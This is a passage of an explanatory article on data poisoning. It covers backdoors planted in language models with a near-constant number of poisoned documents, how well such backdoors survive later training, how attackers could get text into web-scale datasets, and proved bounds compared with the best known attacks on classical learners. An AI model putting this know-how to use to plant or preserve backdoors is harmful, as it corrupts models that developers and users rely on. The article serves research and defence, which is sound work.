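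This explanation is incomplete because unrelated text can also erode a backdoor. All training adjusts the same parameters, so a model may gradually lose an association that no longer appears in its training data. When Souly and colleagues continued Pythia's pretraining on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened. When they put all the poisoned examples at the beginning of Llama's fine-tuning, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the backdoor's success almost to zero. Poisoned documents spread throughout the data keep reinforcing the association. Forgetting may also explain the decline in *Homeopathic Learning* with 500 poisoned examples, since adding clean data widens the gaps between them.

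The near-constant number also prompted a mathematical analysis by Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*. They study a very small model that sorts inputs into two classes. The attacker adds a trigger of strength α to a share π of one class and gives these inputs the wrong label. A stronger trigger changes the input more, which makes it easier to learn but also easier to notice. Seddik and Seddik calculate how strong it must be for a given success rate when π is small:

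- If the model can only reweight fixed features of the input, α must grow in proportion to π^(−1/2).
- If the model can learn a feature of its own that detects the trigger, α need only grow in proportion to π^(−1/4).

If the share is 100 times smaller, the trigger must therefore be ten times as strong in the first case and about 3.2 times as strong in the second. In both cases, accuracy on clean inputs changes only in proportion to π², so testing on clean data would hardly reveal the attack.

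This analysis helps explain why small shares are so dangerous to neural networks, but it doesn't predict that the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant. Between the smallest and largest of Souly and colleagues' models, the poisoned share fell by a factor of about 22. The second rule would require a trigger 2.2 times as strong, but they used the same trigger throughout. The theory also assumes that the model has learned everything it can from unlimited data, so its calculations can include only the share of poisoned examples, not their number.

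None of this contradicts the lethal dose conjecture. The conjecture is about the best possible defence, and ordinary language model training does not use the additional data to defend against poisoning.

### Does later training remove the backdoor?

Souly and colleagues measured the effect of 250 poisoned documents at the end of pretraining, but developers don't release models in that state. The researchers list this among their main caveats, along with the narrow range of behaviours they tested. They also don't know whether the pattern continues in models with more than 13 billion parameters.

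In their own small test, the German backdoor almost disappeared from Pythia after training on German questions with English answers, and in GPT-3.5-turbo it worked on less than 30 per cent of triggered prompts. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that later preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers, also works. Training on clean pairs of answers deactivated a backdoor that fine-tuning had planted to make models comply with harmful requests.

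Other backdoors survived further training. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), fine-tuning software agents on clean data reduced the success of an ordinary backdoor from 100 per cent to 40 per cent in a 7-billion-parameter model and to 49 per cent in a 3-billion-parameter one. Hu and colleagues' strongest backdoor hardly changed, succeeding on 92.0 per cent of prompts after fine-tuning on clean examples, 91.3 per cent after preference training and 92.7 per cent after a final stage in which the agent practised computer tasks.

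The results plausibly differ because the later training opposed some behaviours more directly than others. English answers to German questions contradict a habit of switching to German, and a preference for safe answers contradicts compliance with harmful requests. Hu and colleagues' agents received training that rewarded safe conversation and correct commands, but it probably contained nothing about the attacker's file paths. If this explanation is right, a developer can't rely on general safety training to remove a backdoor whose behaviour nobody has thought of. The experiments can't settle whether it is, because they also differ in many other ways, including model size and the stage at which the poison entered.

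### Getting documents into the training data

An attacker who knows how many poisoned documents are needed must still get them into the developer's training data. Anthropic argues that this has always been the main obstacle, and that knowing the exact number therefore helps attackers less than it helps defenders.

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied how an attacker could guarantee that malicious examples enter such datasets. They examined ten popular datasets and described two attacks that work because many datasets have no fixed, published copy. In one, the attacker times a malicious change to be online when somebody takes a snapshot of a site, so the snapshot includes it even if moderators soon reverse it. To prevent this, the researchers propose taking snapshots in random order, or delaying new content until trusted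 moderators have had time to reverse bad changes. They also supplied integrity checks for a popular program that downloads datasets. At the time, they knew of no real attack of this type.

Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 per cent of the tokens in Wikipedia. According to Zhang and colleagues, Wikipedia makes up 4.3 per cent of the training data of OLMo, an open model, so the attacker could manipulate about 0.28 per cent of that data. Souly and colleagues give 0.27 per cent for Dolma, a pretraining dataset. An attacker who had to control 0.1 per cent of all pretraining text would need more than a third of the Wikipedia text they could manipulate. If 250 documents are enough, they would need far less. In a training set of 260 billion tokens, 0.27 per cent is about 700 million tokens, nearly 1,700 times as much text as those 250 documents contain.

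Attackers could also use routes other than Wikipedia. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, point to public discussion interfaces, which let visitors add text to other people's web pages. They also developed a method for estimating how much of this text remains after developers collect and filter web pages. If one planted text in 20 survived, an attacker would have to plant 5,000 to get 250 into the training data. A fixed survival rate multiplies the number of texts an attacker must plant by the same amount, whatever the size of the corpus.

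### Where the share should still matter

An attacker who wants to make a model worse in general has to compete with all the honest text. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured this type of damage by comparing poisoned models with clean ones that had trained for equally long. The relative increase in perplexity on clean text approximately followed a power law,

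Δ ≈ C εᵃ,

where ε is the poisoned share of the tokens. Their theory of smooth learning problems gives an exponent *a* of 2, so that halving the share would reduce the damage to a quarter. The exponents they measured were not whole numbers, which they attribute to rare but influential examples in the honest data. Both C and *a* also changed with the size of the model and the length of training, so no single critical share follows from the law. But if the two stay the same, an attacker facing ten times as much text needs ten times as much poison for the same damage.

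The same should hold for an attacker who wants to change what a model says about a well-known subject without using a trigger. If thousands of documents correctly name the capital of France, 250 false ones have to compete with them. The relevant share is then the attacker's share of the text on that subject, which may be tiny for France but nearly all of it for an obscure company. This is again an inference, although the attack on SpamBayes similarly changed the scores of rare words much more than those of common ones.

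An attacker planting a backdoor may still need to limit the share of poisoned examples so that the backdoor stays hidden. In Pallakonda and colleagues' experiments, the clean examples taught the agent when not to misbehave. When poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of the 36 models with an installed backdoor misbehaved on at most 2 per cent of requests without the trigger, compared with only 7 of 27 when poisoned examples were in the majority. Clean examples may also help an attacker plant the backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, the small open model Gemma-3-4b-it needed about 50,000 poisoned examples to learn a backdoor that made it answer in German when trained on those alone. When the training set also contained 97,500 clean examples, 2,500 poisoned ones made it answer in German 92 per cent of the time, though this result comes from a single run.

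## Why are tight bounds rare?

A tight bound on the critical share requires a proof that no attack succeeds below it and a known attack that succeeds just above it. For most learners, researchers have at most one of these. They have an attack on SpamBayes but haven't proved a minimum share that an attacker needs. Voting certificates do prove a minimum, but no known attack succeeds just above it.

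Kloft and Laskov obtained both results for the centroid detector because its mathematics is unusually simple. Each accepted point moves the centre by a fixed fraction of the distance between them, so an analyst can add up the effects of many points without running the detector. The same formula, c + r a, gives the best attack point throughout the attack. Honest requests affect the expected displacement only through their mean, so in the basic model the analyst needs to know only that mean. Even a small change to the detector, such as the nearest-out rule, can remove these simplifications.

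### The search for the best attack

A two-class *support vector machine* (SVM) separates two kinds of example, such as spam and legitimate mail, with a boundary that leaves as wide a margin as possible on both sides. Training minimises the *hinge loss*, which is zero for an example on the correct side and outside the margin, 1 for an example exactly on the boundary, and increases with distance on the wrong side.

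An attacker who wants the SVM to make many mistakes has to solve one optimisation problem inside another. They choose points that maximise the trained model's errors, but training is itself a minimisation whose result depends on those points. For the centroid detector, the inner problem is just calculating a mean. For an SVM, the attacker has to retrain the model to evaluate each candidate attack. According to Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, such nested problems are in general non-convex and intractable to solve exactly. *Non-convex* here means that the attacker's gain, as a function of the points' positions, may have many peaks, so a search that always moves uphill can stop at a low one.

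Biggio, Nelson and Laskov used such an uphill search in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*. They copied a training image, gave it the wrong label, and retrained the SVM. They calculated which small change to the image would most increase the loss on 500 other images, made that change, and repeated the process until the loss stopped rising. In the runs they present, with 100 training images of two handwritten digits, a single attack image raised the error rate from 2–5 per cent to 15–20 per cent.

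The attack uses one image, the fewest possible, but a better image might do more damage. For artificial data in two dimensions, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov could calculate the error for every position of the attack point within a square and confirm that their search had found a good peak. A 784-pixel image has far too many possible versions for this check. The researchers call their method "arguably a crude algorithmic procedure".

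When an attack searches poorly for harmful data, the learner looks safer than it is. *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2020) compared a new attack with an earlier one from Koh and colleagues. The learner used logistic regression to predict from census records whether a person had a high income. The attacker wanted it to misclassify a group of low-income people, all of whom it classified correctly when trained on clean data. With 1,630 poisoned records among about 17,300, the earlier attack left the accuracy on this group at 95.8 per cent, while the new one reduced it to 0.5 per cent. Someone who had tested only the earlier attack would have concluded that the learner could withstand training data that was more than 9 per cent poisoned.

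The same thing happened in research on attacks that alter the input to a trained model. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner defeated seven of nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. Some of the defences had appeared to work only because they interfered with the gradients that standard attacks rely on.

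### A bound on the loss, with an attack to match

*Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) shows how to avoid the nested problem for some learners. In its setup, the operator removes outliers with two filters and trains an SVM on the remaining data. One filter resembles the centroid detector and discards any example too far from the mean of its class. The other measures distance only along the line between the two class means.

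The attacker wants to raise the loss on new examples. If the training set is large enough, that loss is close to the loss on the clean training examples, which can't exceed the total loss on the clean and poisoned examples because no example has a negative loss. A limit on the total training loss is therefore approximately a limit on the damage.

The total training loss is easier to limit because it is what the learner minimises. Take any fixed model θ. Whatever the attacker adds, the trained model has a total loss no higher than that of θ, since the learner could have chosen θ. The most harmful attack on θ puts every poisoned point where θ has its largest loss. With ε poisoned points for each clean one, the total loss per clean example is therefore at most

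U(θ) = (average loss of θ on clean data) + ε × (largest loss of θ at any point the filter accepts).

For example, if θ has an average loss of 0.05 on the clean data and a loss of at most 2 at any accepted point, and ε = 0.03, then the limit is 0.05 + 0.03 × 2 = 0.11.

Every model θ gives a valid upper bound U, so Steinhardt and colleagues search for the lowest one. Their program repeatedly finds the accepted point with the largest loss under the current model, then adjusts the model to reduce that loss. The lowest U it finds is the final bound, and the points it found form a candidate attack.

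In this calculation the learner commits to a model and the attacker then responds, whereas in reality the attacker chooses the poison before the learner fits a model to the poisoned data. Reversing the order can only favour the attacker, so the bound remains valid. Steinhardt and colleagues prove that if the loss is a convex function of the model's parameters (it has no separate valleys in which training could get stuck), the candidate attack approaches the bound as the number of poisoned points grows. One run of the program then provides both the bound and an attack that nearly reaches it.

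They tested the method on two image datasets, MNIST-1-7 (handwritten ones and sevens) and Dogfish (photographs of dogs and fish). The attack reached the bound on both. Even with 30 poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones, the bound on the loss stayed below 0.1. A misclassified example has a hinge loss of at least 1, so a limit on the average loss also limits the error rate. The certified limits on the error rate were 7 per cent for MNIST-1-7 and 10 per cent for Dogfish, but no tested attack produced an error rate above 4 per cent on either dataset. The bound is therefore tight for the training loss but leaves a gap for the error rate, which is what an operator cares about.

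Tight bounds are harder to get for text, because the features are usually word counts, which must be whole numbers. To keep the calculation manageable, Steinhardt and colleagues computed a bound that allows fractional counts, which a real attack can't use. They found a relatively large gap between the bound and their attack on a set of Enron emails and on IMDB, a collection of 25,000 reviews with almost 90,000 different words. The IMDB attack still raised the error rate from 12 to 23 per cent with only 3 poisoned reviews for every 100 clean ones, even though the filters used the true class means, which no real operator knows. Steinhardt and colleagues attribute the attack's strength to the large number of irrelevant words, which let the attacker change an example without moving it outside the filter.

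### How later attacks passed the filters

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang returned to the subject the following year with stronger attacks and five filters. Two were the filters from 2017. The other three discarded examples that

- a model trained on all the data fitted badly;
- lay far from the main directions in which the data varied;
- lay far from their fifth-nearest neighbour.

Each filter removed 5 per cent of the examples in each class. The attacker could add up to 3 poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones and did not know which filter the operator would use.

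The attacks place the poisoned examples close together, so that each has near neighbours, the cluster becomes one of the main patterns in the data, and the model is more likely to fit it. A small cluster hardly moves a class mean, so clustering alone doesn't get the examples past the two filters from 2017. The attacks also keep the examples within the distances that these filters accept.

Koh and colleagues proved that an attacker facing a two-class SVM or logistic regression needs copies of only two different points, as long as the filter is fixed and accepts a convex region (one without dents or holes) for each class. Such an attack can produce any model that another attack can, using no more points in total. This makes the search for an attack much smaller. Three per cent of the Enron training set is 124 emails with about 5,100 word counts each, so an attacker who made every email different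 would have more than 630,000 numbers to choose. With only two different emails, the attacker has about 10,000.

To avoid the nested problem, two of the three attacks first choose a *decoy*, a harmful model that the learner might plausibly be made to produce. One of them, the KKT attack, then looks for poisoned points that would make training end at the decoy. This earlier attack failed against logistic regression in the comparison by Suya and colleagues. Against an SVM it worked well, reaching an error rate of 17 per cent on the Enron emails in 27 seconds, while the uphill search took 286 minutes.

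The strongest attack, *min-max*, improved on the one from 2017. It raised the error rate from 3 to 24 per cent on the Enron emails and from 12 to 29 per cent on IMDB, whichever of the five filters the operator used. Part of the improvement came from better handling of the requirement that word counts be whole numbers. If a program rounds a count of 0.01 to 1 with a probability of 1 per cent and to 0 otherwise, the average count stays the same, but the average squared count rises from 0.0001 to 0.01. Over thousands of words, this increase can make the filter reject a point. Koh and colleagues allowed for this when choosing their points.

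These results did not break any of the 2017 certificates. Koh and colleagues point out that the two studies agree. The earlier one had certified MNIST-1-7 and, to a lesser extent, Dogfish at low levels of poisoning, but not the Enron emails or IMDB. The new attacks show what can go wrong when an analyst treats the total training loss as a measure of damage. An attacker can raise the total loss by adding points that the model never learns to fit. These points have a high loss themselves but hardly affect the loss on the clean data, and a filter that discards badly fitted examples removes them. Against that filter, the 2017 attack (with the better handling of whole words) reached only 10 per cent on the Enron emails. With a decoy, which the poisoned points must fit well, it reached 24 per cent. The upper bound still holds in such a case, but the attack that comes with it can do much less damage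 than a better attack would.

The 2017 certificates also assume that poison doesn't affect the filter. A real operator must calculate the class means from data that may already contain poison. This matters little at 3 poisoned examples per 100 clean ones. At 30 per 100, Steinhardt and colleagues found that poison could shift a class mean far enough to rotate the filter based on the line between the means, so that it accepted points well outside its original limits. The error rate on MNIST-1-7 then rose to 40 per cent, compared with a certified limit of 7 per cent for the filter with the true means. The uphill search from 2018, which also allowed for changes in the filter, raised the error by only 7.5 percentage points at the same level of poisoning, so the filter would have looked far more robust without the specialised attack.

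The hinge loss also contributes to the damage. An attacker can create a few points with a very large hinge loss, and the learner will misclassify many clean examples to reduce it. Koh and colleagues note that minimising the number of mistakes instead would limit the additional error, at least on the training data, to about ε/(1 − ε), where ε is the attacker's share of the data. Kearns and Li's ideal learner has the same limit. With 3 per cent of the data poisoned, the limit is about 3 percentage points, but the error rate on the Enron emails rose by 21. A tight bound for the best possible learner is therefore of little use to someone running an ordinary one.

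### How large are the gaps?

Suya and colleagues measured the gap in numbers of poisoned points. They considered an attacker who wants the learner to end up with a particular model, the *target*. At each step, their attack trains a model on the data so far and adds the point where this model's loss exceeds the target's by the most. They prove that the trained model comes ever closer to the target for convex losses with suitable training settings.

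They also prove a minimum number of points. Suppose a rival model has a total loss on the clean data that is 500 lower than the target's. The learner will prefer the rival unless the poisoned points outweigh this advantage. If the target's loss on any single point is at most 2 lower than the rival's, the attacker needs at least 500/2 = 250 points. In general, leaving out the penalty for large parameters, the number of points *m* must satisfy

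m ≥ (target's loss on clean data − rival's loss on clean data) / (largest advantage of the target at any single point).

Every rival gives a valid minimum, and Suya and colleagues used the best one among the models that their attack produced along the way.

For SVMs on the census data, the attack needed between 12 and 16 per cent more points than the proved minimum; in the closest case, it used 1,866 points against a minimum of 1,667. It needed between 1.3 and 2 times the minimum on MNIST-1-7, and about twice the minimum on Dogfish. Suya and colleagues say that more efficient attacks may exist for the image datasets. The minimum could also be too low, since they compared the target with only some of the possible rival models.

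The minimum number of points an attacker needs could not be calculated for logistic regression. The formula's denominator depends on the largest advantage that the target has at any point, and finding that maximum for logistic regression is a non-convex problem. A search that missed the true maximum would make the denominator too small and the calculated minimum too high, so an attacker might succeed with fewer points.

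Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, asked why attacks on neural networks did so little damage. An attack with 3 poisoned examples per 100 clean ones lowered the accuracy of a small network on MNIST by only 1.1 percentage points. Overwriting the network's parameters directly lowered it by 24.8 points, even though this changed the parameters less. Very harmful models therefore existed close to the clean one, but either nobody had found the data that would make training produce them, or no such data existed.

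For some learners, Lu and colleagues can tell which is the case. Training stops at a target model only if the gradients of all the examples add up to zero there. In logistic regression, let *t* be the model's score for an example, counted as positive if the example is on the correct side. The part of the gradient that points in the direction of the model's own parameters is then

−t / (1 + exp(t)).

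This can be as large as the attacker likes, but never less than about −0.278. If the clean examples contribute an average of *s*, and *s* is positive, the attacker needs at least

τ = s / 0.278

poisoned examples per clean one to cancel it. With s = 0.02, that is 7.2 for every 100 clean examples, or 6.7 per cent of all the data. Below this threshold no poisoned data can produce the target. Above it, suitable data exist if the attacker may use any input at all. If the attacker can use only some inputs, the threshold is still necessary but may not be enough.

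If *s* is negative, any share above zero is enough. The same holds for every target in linear regression with squared errors, because a single example can contribute an arbitrarily large gradient in any direction. This agrees with Hoang's result that one poisoned point can control such a learner.

For a given target model, the threshold of Lu and colleagues is as tight as Kloft and Laskov's formula. But attackers rarely care about one particular model. If the goal is an error rate of 10 per cent, countless models would achieve it, and the critical share is the smallest share of the data that produces any of them. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that searching through all these models may not be feasible. The search is trivial for the centroid detector, because any centre within one radius of the exploit works, and the one that requires the smallest share lies on the straight line from c₀ to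 the exploit.

### Attempts to close the gap

Gaps remain even for very simple learners. *Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions* (2026) studies database indexes that use a straight line to predict from a record's key where the record is stored. An attacker can insert keys that make the prediction worse. The gap between the proved limit on the damage and the damage done by a greedy attack, which adds the best key at each step, was sometimes relatively large. Part of the gap comes from the attack, because the best key at each step may not belong to the best set of keys. The rest comes from the bound, which allows the attacker to insert the same key more than once and reverses the order of play, as the bound of Steinhardt and colleagues does.

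One way to avoid such approximations is to search all possible attacks exactly. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) describes its method as the first general framework for "sound and complete" certification of standard training. Such a method certifies a model if and only if no attack within the budget could defeat it, so in principle its bounds are tight. But the time needed to solve a mixed-integer program, which combines continuous quantities with yes/no choices, can grow exponentially with the program's size, so the method will probably remain impractical for large models.

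Most certificates are somewhat loose so that they can be computed quickly. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) calculates upper limits on the success of several types of attack, including backdoors. A limit for backdoors must cover every possible change to the training data combined with every permitted trigger, so the calculation can overestimate the attacker in more ways. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) derives certificates for learners that train continually while the attacker adapts, as Kloft and Laskov's attacker does.

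Some authors also use "tight" in a weaker sense. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) presents one of a family of methods that introduce randomness and take a vote over the results. The certificate depends on how far an attacker can change the distribution of those results. If it is calculated from only each class's share of the votes and an exact measure of how far poison can change the distribution, the certificate is tight in the sense that no better one could follow from the same information. Some model with the same vote shares would fail just beyond the certified range, though the operator's own model might not. In practice the framework replaces the exact measure with a simpler upper limit, so the certificate may not be tight even in this weaker sense.

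### Assumptions that the operator can't check

A bound may be tight within its model and still fail because the model is wrong. For example, Kloft and Laskov's critical share is too high if honest traffic drifts towards the exploit. An operator who sees the traffic's mean move can't easily tell whether honest visitors or an attacker moved it. Steinhardt and colleagues' certificates require a clean copy of the training data, which the operator of a running system presumably doesn't have. The researchers therefore recommend using their method to compare defences at the design stage, not to guarantee a deployed system's performance.

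The attacker's share is just as uncertain. Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify MNIST-1-7 against up to 5 poisoned examples per 100 clean ones when they calculated their filters from the poisoned data, but their attack with 30 per 100 caused errors on 40 per cent of new images. The certificate is useful only to an operator who has reason to believe that the attacker controls less than 5 per cent. Operators generally can't learn this from the data, but they may be able to infer it from limits on accounts or addresses.

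Bounds also differ in which circumstances they cover. Kloft and Laskov average over the random order in which honest and hostile requests arrive, so their bound doesn't cover an attacker who sends requests in a burst. Steinhardt and colleagues consider the worst set of poisoned examples for one particular dataset, so a lucky attacker can't exceed their bound, but it may not hold for another dataset. Kearns and Li also consider the worst distribution of honest data. A bound that covers more of these circumstances is likely to be more pessimistic for a particular operator, and real attacks are less likely to come close to it.

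### Does a loose bound still help?

A bound that overestimates the attacker's power is still a valid guarantee. For one of the Dogfish targets, Suya and colleagues prove that an attacker needs at least 15 points, and their attack uses 32. An operator who wants to keep an attacker from reaching this target can safely accept 14 untrusted examples, but accepting 31 is safe only if nobody finds a better attack. For the census target where the two numbers are closest, they are 1,666 and 1,865, so an operator would lose little by relying on the lower one.

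A loose bound does harm when an operator weakens a system to guarantee its safety against attacks that can't happen. Rejecting untrusted data leaves less to learn from, and dividing the data among many voting models makes each of them less accurate. A very loose bound can also fail to show whether a system is in danger at all. The lack of a certificate for IMDB could have meant only that the mathematics was weak, until an attack showed that the danger was real.

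Some researchers object more generally to measuring security by the best possible attack. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that Apruzzese and colleagues, who worked with industry on *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, could not identify anyone who had used gradients to craft a real attack. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that intruders have no access to a network intrusion detector's gradients, that outsiders can't easily query it, and that simple changes that require no knowledge of the model are more practical. It concludes that most defences against gradient-based attacks take a lot of resources and achieve little in this field.

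Others doubt that the missing gradients make much difference. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that an attacker could try random changes and keep the best, and assumes that the attack would otherwise resemble the gradient-based search.

This dispute concerns attacks on trained models, so it bears only indirectly on poisoning. An attacker may need no gradients to poison a learner. The best attack on the centroid detector is a point on a straight line, and a word list was enough to ruin SpamBayes. The objection is stronger against attacks that require detailed knowledge of the victim. Koh and colleagues' attacks assume that the attacker knows the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure. When the researchers changed the training procedure or the loss function without adapting the attacks, the filter for badly fitted examples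 significantly reduced the damage, but the attacks still worked against the other filters. They suggest that an attacker could compensate for such changes by choosing points that the model fits more easily.

Evidence about past attackers helps an operator decide which defences to prioritise. It is a poor basis for deciding how much untrusted data to accept, because attackers can change their methods once simple ones stop working. That decision needs a proved limit, even a loose one. The gap between the upper and lower bounds shows how overcautious the limit may be.

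The table compares some of the proved limits with the best attacks described here. For the SVMs with target models, it gives the limits and attack sizes as numbers of poisoned points.

| Learner and goal | Proved limit | Best attack | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centroid detector, average displacement of 0.179 | Impossible with up to 15.2% of traffic | Succeeds with any larger share | None |
| The same exploit on recorded web traffic | 14.8%, with a false-positive limit of 0.005 | Succeeded at 16%, failed at 14% | At most 1.2 percentage points |
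| Logistic regression, one given target, any input allowed | Impossible below τ | Possible above τ | None for that target |
| SVM on census data, three targets | 1,667 to 1,863 | 1,866 to 2,163 | 12 to 16% more points |
| SVM on MNIST-1-7, three targets | 874 to 4,904 | 1,737 to 6,192 | 26 to 99% more points |
| SVM on Dogfish, three targets | 15 to 83 | 32 to 169 | 98 to 113% more points |
| SVM on MNIST-1-7, filters with true means, 30 poisoned per 100 clean | At most 7% errors | At most 4% errors | At least 3 percentage points |
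| SVM on Dogfish, same conditions | At most 10% errors | At most 4% errors | At least 6 percentage points |
| SVM on IMDB, 3 poisoned per 100 clean | No certificate | 29% errors | Unknown |
| SpamBayes, making the filter useless | No proved minimum | 1% of training messages | Unknown |
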